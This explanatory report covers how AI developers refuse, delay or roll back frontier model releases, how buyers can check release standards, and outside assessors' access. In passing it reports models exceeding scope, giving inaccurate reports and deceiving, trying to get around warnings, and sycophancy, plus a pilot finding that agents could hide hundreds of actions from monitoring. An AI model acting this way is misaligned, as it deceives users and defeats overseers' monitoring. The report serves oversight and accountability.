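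A spokesperson for OpenAI replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may hold back even when doing so is costly. The spokesperson gave the example of a delay to pretraining, apparently the one Amodei described six days later. Neither company denied in these replies that employees had such doubts.

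The article is good evidence of a serious dispute inside both companies, but weaker evidence about any particular model. The sources are anonymous, and Mills does not name a model that failed a release test or give a score. It is also unclear what share of employees "many" represents. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) cites a letter that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July. The letter shows that concern is widespread, but the signatories asked for the tools to slow development if necessary, not for an immediate pause.

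OpenAI also put GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on sale a week before the article appeared, and began adding a version of Sol for everyday conversation to ChatGPT one day before it appeared. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) stresses that these are not the unreleased systems the employees were worried about. OpenAI could therefore be applying its standard properly to the models it sells while its staff have good reason to fear the next ones.

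If the companies did reserve their strongest models for internal use, they might refuse releases less often, because a model that executives never propose for release cannot fail a release standard. The company would then have no refusal to announce. Its employees would still work with the model, which is the risk Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged.

### How the cases differ

Developers that withheld a model because of a dangerous capability usually released it, or one like it, to the public once they were more confident in their safeguards or their assessment of the risk. This took about three weeks for gpt-oss and nine months for the full GPT-2. Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, which was at least as capable. When the problem was the model's behaviour, developers replaced or changed the model. OpenAI restored an older GPT-4o and moved on from GPT-6.1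 Astra to GPT-6.2, while Anthropic retrained Opus 4. Customers waiting for a model with a behavioural fault may therefore never get that version.

A developer can also lose less money when the problem is a model's capabilities, because it can still sell the model to customers it trusts. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens for partners that had used up their free credits. Limiting access to GPT-6.1 Astra would not have fixed its faults.

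The delay of GPT-6 Astra is the only case in the table that the developer attributed to a published threshold. The public record contains no case of a company refusing outright to release a finished model because of such a threshold. The two strongest decisions to withhold in 2026, on Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, were based on judgement or on standards that outsiders cannot read. Developers have thus relied more on judgement than on written rules to keep models from the public, though a rule may also have an unseen effect if staff fix a model early because they know it would fail.

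Companies disclosed most of the cases themselves, but the quality of disclosure varied with the type of problem. When the concern was capability, as with gpt-oss, Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, the developers published detailed test results. Users exposed the faults in the GPT-4o and Grok updates, and Beaumont credits The Wall Street Journal with the first report on GPT-6.1 Astra. Developers may find it easier to admit that a model is too powerful than that it does not follow instructions. Anthropic's account of the early Opus 4 is an exception, though Anthropic already had a repaired model to sell when it published the account.

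## How an outside buyer can check when a standard was last used

Developers don't have to announce refusals, so a customer has to combine information from several kinds of document to find out when a standard last had an effect. A customer can confirm a refusal this way, but finding no record of one doesn't prove that none happened.

Developers apply their standards at every release, and most models pass, so the useful date is when a review last led a developer to refuse, delay, limit or roll back a release.

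### The procedure

1. **Find the standard.** Download the developer's current safety framework and its earlier versions, note their dates, and compare what they require for release. Check which models the framework covers. OpenAI, for example, applies its *Frontier Governance Framework* to models it has deployed externally and only in some cases to internal ones, so a model it refuses to release may fall outside the document.
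2. **Find the system card for the exact model.** Match the full name and version on the order form, not just the number.
3. **Read the change log.** Look for corrected results, new variants and rewritten conclusions, and save a dated copy of the card.
4. **Look for a decision and a person.** Note what the company decided, which rule it cited and who made the decision. The official who explains a decision to reporters may not have made it.
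5. **Search other records.** These include the developer's incident reports and safety posts, regulators' publications, securities filings, outside assessors' reports and the press.
6. **Ask the supplier in writing.** Keep the question and the reply together.

Securities filings are easy to overlook, but Anthropic used one in November to disclose that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. If the whole search finds nothing, the buyer should record "no public case found" and the date of the search, rather than "never".

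### Matching the card to the product

OpenAI sold GPT-5.4 Pro without its own system card. The card it published at launch covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. Pro versions generally use more computing power on each answer, so a buyer who relied on the test results for Thinking may have underestimated what Pro can do.

A card may also be filed under an unexpected name. OpenAI published the safety results for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October. They include tests of whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users, which are close to the areas where GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. But these results are for Terra and can't replace the missing ones for Astra.

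Press coverage can add to the confusion. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reported that GPT-6.1 Sol failed 4.3% of a set of computer-use safety tests, compared with 2.4% for "Astra", and then discussed why OpenAI had held Astra back. The 2.4% figure is for GPT-6 Astra, which was on sale, but the model OpenAI held back was GPT-6.1 Astra. A hurried reader could conclude that OpenAI had withheld the safer model.

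Change logs can help a buyer understand why published figures differ. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI originally reported that the model tried to get around warnings in 19% of tests. On 22 September it noted in the log that it had updated some of its alignment tests, which may explain why Digital Trends later gave the figure as 17.4%. The same day, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health test that it had configured wrongly. OpenAI also cautions that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, so a buyer should compare two models within one card where possible.

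A buyer should save a model's card on launch day, because the developer may edit it. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI softened a passage about AI self-improvement in the GPT-6.2 card on the day it launched. The passage first said that self-improvement was coming, and the edited version said that it might happen someday.

### Six questions for the supplier

A general question such as "Do you have a rigorous safety process?" invites a general answer. These questions ask for dates, names and numbers:

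1. Which written standard did this exact model have to meet before release, and what are the standard's version number and date?
2. Since 1 January 2025, which of your release reviews ended in refusal, delay, limited release or rollback? Please give the date and outcome of each, or state that there were none.
3. In the most recent case, which requirement did the model fail, what was its result, and what was the pass mark?
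4. Who made that decision, who could have overruled it, and has anyone overruled a safety objection since that date?
5. On which safety tests did the model we are buying do worse than the one it replaced, and why did you accept each decline?
6. Do your staff, or any customers, still use a model that failed its release review?

The second question lists outcomes because a supplier that calls a refusal a delay could otherwise truthfully answer that it has refused nothing. The sixth question matters to customers whose data passes through the supplier's internal systems, where the supplier may still be using a rejected model.

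Developers sometimes answer such questions. In a questionnaire published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the outside organisations that had tested its models, including the US and UK government institutes, METR and Apollo Research. But the institute publicly grades AI companies, so it has more leverage than most customers. A supplier may have legitimate reasons not to answer, so silence is weak evidence of a hidden failure. The buyer does learn that the supplier will not support its safety claims on that point.

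### Contract terms

A large customer can turn some of these questions into duties. The periods below are suggestions.

- **Fixed version:** The supplier keeps the agreed version available and unchanged for 12 months, except for urgent security fixes, which it reports within two days.
- **Notice of updates:** The supplier gives 30 days' notice before it changes the model, its standing instructions or its filters, and provides safety results for the old and new versions.
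- **Failed reviews:** The supplier discloses within 30 days any refusal, delay or rollback in the same product line, with the reason and the requirement involved. It may do so in confidence.
- **Changes to the standard:** The supplier sends the customer any change to its release standard, marked against the previous text, before it relies on that change to release a model.
- **Return:** The customer may go back to the previous version for 90 days if the new one fails the customer's own tests.
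- **Accuracy:** The supplier's written answers form part of the contract, and a materially false answer entitles the customer to end it.

A fixed version protects a customer from an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic, but it also keeps any faults in the old model, so the customer needs both the exception for security fixes and the safety results for the new version. Small customers will usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms. They can still choose a dated version where the supplier offers one, and run a few dozen of their own tasks on each update before switching.

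Confidential disclosure helps only the customer who negotiated it. It may also make public disclosure less likely, because the buyers with the most influence no longer need it.

### The procedure applied to GPT-6.1 Astra

The table compares what a buyer could have found before The Wall Street Journal's report of 28 September 2026 with what was public by early December.

| What to look for | Before the report | Afterwards |
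|---|---|---|
| Written standard | A Preparedness Framework with no threshold for scope violations or false reports | The same framework |
| System card | One for GPT-6 Astra, none for GPT-6.1 Astra | Cards for other 6.1 models and for GPT-6.2 |
| Change log | No mention of GPT-6.1 Astra | An entry on 29 September, about a different product |
| Decision | None | A statement on 28 September and a mention in a post on 18 November |
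| Decision-maker | None | An official who explained the decision, but nobody identified as having made it |
| Test results | None | Worse than its predecessor in two unnamed evaluations |

Before the report, the best clue was in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw failures that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, and the company paused access. It then built new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring and restored limited access. A careful buyer could have inferred from this that OpenAI would withhold a model because of its behaviour, but not how bad the behaviour would have to be.

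The GPT-6 Astra card supported the same conclusion. In it, OpenAI described alignment tests that could block internal use but gave no pass mark for them. OpenAI also described a period of restricted use before more staff could run Astra models as coding agents. A buyer who had read both the card and the early forum post mentioning version 6.1 still would not have known that the model was failing or that OpenAI was considering withholding it.

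*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation on the same day as the Journal's article. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would have announced the decision without the article. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, so customers might eventually have asked what had happened to it, but the company could have said that the schedule had changed.

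The article also contains the most specific test result now public. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Saachi Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The article did not name the evaluations, but they may correspond to the two faults she described. OpenAI's post of 18 November added no results.

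A buyer filling in the record on 5 December could write that OpenAI's last known refusal concerned GPT-6.1 Astra, was based on an unpublished standard and became public on 28 September 2026. The date of the decision is unknown. A published OpenAI threshold last had a known effect when a finding on 6 August led to the delay of GPT-6 Astra.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

An assessor who works inside a company can see records that a buyer cannot. OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire give less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman had promised in September, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. thezvi sets out their terms:

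- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. It will see selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities within that run and sample saved versions of the model. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depends on agreement about its scope.
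- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that are only in internal use.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models to help monitor and correct training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

Critics objected most to the control that OpenAI keeps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which staff the team meets. It can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry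 it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees. These are fair points about a first attempt, and OpenAI does run a real risk of visitors taking its methods to rivals. But Altman had already promised more. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher OpenAI had recently dismissed, wrote that outside auditors were still negotiating small improvements in access during Balesni's last week there.

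Saved models and training records are good evidence of whether a model misbehaves, but poor evidence of whether executives followed the company's standard, because people make release decisions in meetings, messages and memos. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is what a buyer most needs to know.

The new terms do improve on a pilot that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, ran at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it, and they had not verified OpenAI's repairs. Under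 the new terms, Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has arranged for staff from Accenture, a consulting firm, to work inside the company and test its most advanced models, according to World Journal's *OpenAI安全評估提前到訓練階段 AI雙雄新模型「降價」搶客*. METR, which has a longer public record at Anthropic, takes no payment for its reviews, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

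METR has shown that an assessor with privileged access can publicly disagree with the company. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the section on this risk, along with non-public material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim.

METR (2026) also read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the redactions against four criteria. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. A reader who trusts METR can therefore rely on those conclusions without seeing the redacted text.

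The November 2026 review gave readers less assurance. METR spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's statement on the terms, reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could publish its overall conclusions on risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. The conclusions did depend on redacted material, because Anthropic had removed much of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

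In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. That is a strong reason to hide research methods, but a much weaker one to hide the date and outcome of a release review, which would teach a rival almost nothing about training.

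Despite the redactions, METR's work gave buyers two facts they could not have found in Anthropic's public documents. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR found the company's public August risk report understated the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR described three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that had finished training between July and October.

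An unreleased model has not necessarily failed a review. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* could only list possible reasons for keeping Model 2 internal. Anthropic might have specialised it for its own work, or judged it too dangerous to sell. An assessor's refusal to assess a model also does not show that the developer withheld it. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a public list of its assessments, records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released.

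### Whether an assessor may report a refusal

None of the published terms gives an assessor an explicit right to report that a developer refused to release a model. Transluce comes closest to addressing this, because it and OpenAI intend to hold a second assessment, of about eight weeks in early 2027, that would cover how test results inform release decisions. But if the ban on publishing results about internal-only models still applied, Transluce could not describe the tests of a withheld model like GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model would still be internal.

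Apollo might report that OpenAI had withheld a model, but only if the model's attempts to subvert controls led to that decision and Apollo could establish this from the records it sees. Even then, OpenAI could ask Apollo to redact the finding as confidential. METR's work at OpenAI covers one training run, and its November terms with Anthropic would have let Anthropic redact an unannounced decision to withhold a model as non-public information.

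Developers could close this gap without giving assessors wider access. Each agreement would need a clause allowing the assessor to publish, after a fixed delay, the date, outcome and general reason for any release review it learns about.

### The drug regulator's rejection letters

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides it cannot approve a drug in its present form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the deficiencies. The FDA long kept these letters confidential, so investors and patients depended on what the companies chose to announce.

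Lurie, Chahal and colleagues compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases in a 2015 BMJ paper. In 11 cases the company issued no press release, and in another 13 the release matched none of the FDA's stated reasons. The releases reflected 93 of the 687 statements in the letters, or 14%. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who had taken the drug, and only one of the corresponding releases mentioned this.

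In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters about products it had since approved. That September it added 89 more, including letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. It also promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them. Before publishing a letter, it removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

A public register of refused AI models could follow the same principle but would need a different mechanism. A drug company must apply to an outside body, which writes the refusal letter. An AI developer mostly refuses its own models, so no outsider has a document to publish. The law would have to require the developer to file an entry and define when that duty begins. It could begin when staff submit a model's test results for a release decision. From then on, the developer would have to file an entry for every outcome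 other than an ordinary release, including the quiet withdrawal of the model from review.

A register entry could be short. For GPT-6.1 Astra, it might give the date of the decision, the type of model, the outcome (refused), the reasons (scope violations and inaccurate reports), the clause of the standard that applied, and whether staff still used the model. OpenAI has already published the outcome and reasons without obvious harm to its business secrets. New York's AI office, which can add reporting requirements, could run such a register.

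Developers could reasonably object that rivals would learn from even a short entry that a model exists and roughly how far along it is. Delaying publication by 60 or 90 days would remove most of the entry's value to rivals, and a regulator can redact secrets without hiding the decision, as the FDA does.

Security is a better reason for exceptions. Publicly listing a model as too dangerous to sell could attract people who want to steal it. Anthropic accepted this risk when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, as did OpenAI when it disclosed that GPT-6 Astra might be at its Critical threshold. A smaller company with weaker security might not be able to accept that risk. It could file its entry confidentially and publish it once a regulator agreed that its protections were adequate.

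The hardest objection to answer is that a register would give companies a reason to avoid recording failures. Executives could cancel a doubtful model before its review, call it a research prototype, or lower the standard so that the model passed. Staff might hesitate to write "fail" in a document that could become public. A company that reviewed its models honestly would then look worse than one that kept no records.

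Several rules would reduce this problem. The duty to file could also begin when employees start using a model for practical work or when the company gives it to outside testers for a planned launch, since both events leave evidence. Each company could publish its number of reviews and refusals, and file a signed statement in any year without a refusal. Penalties could apply to false statements and missing entries, but never to refusals. Legal protection for employees who report an omission would also help, because they may be the only people who know about it.

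Some companies would still drop a model informally before any of these events, and a register would miss those cases, as the public record does now. But the register would have recorded the refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra whether or not a newspaper found out.
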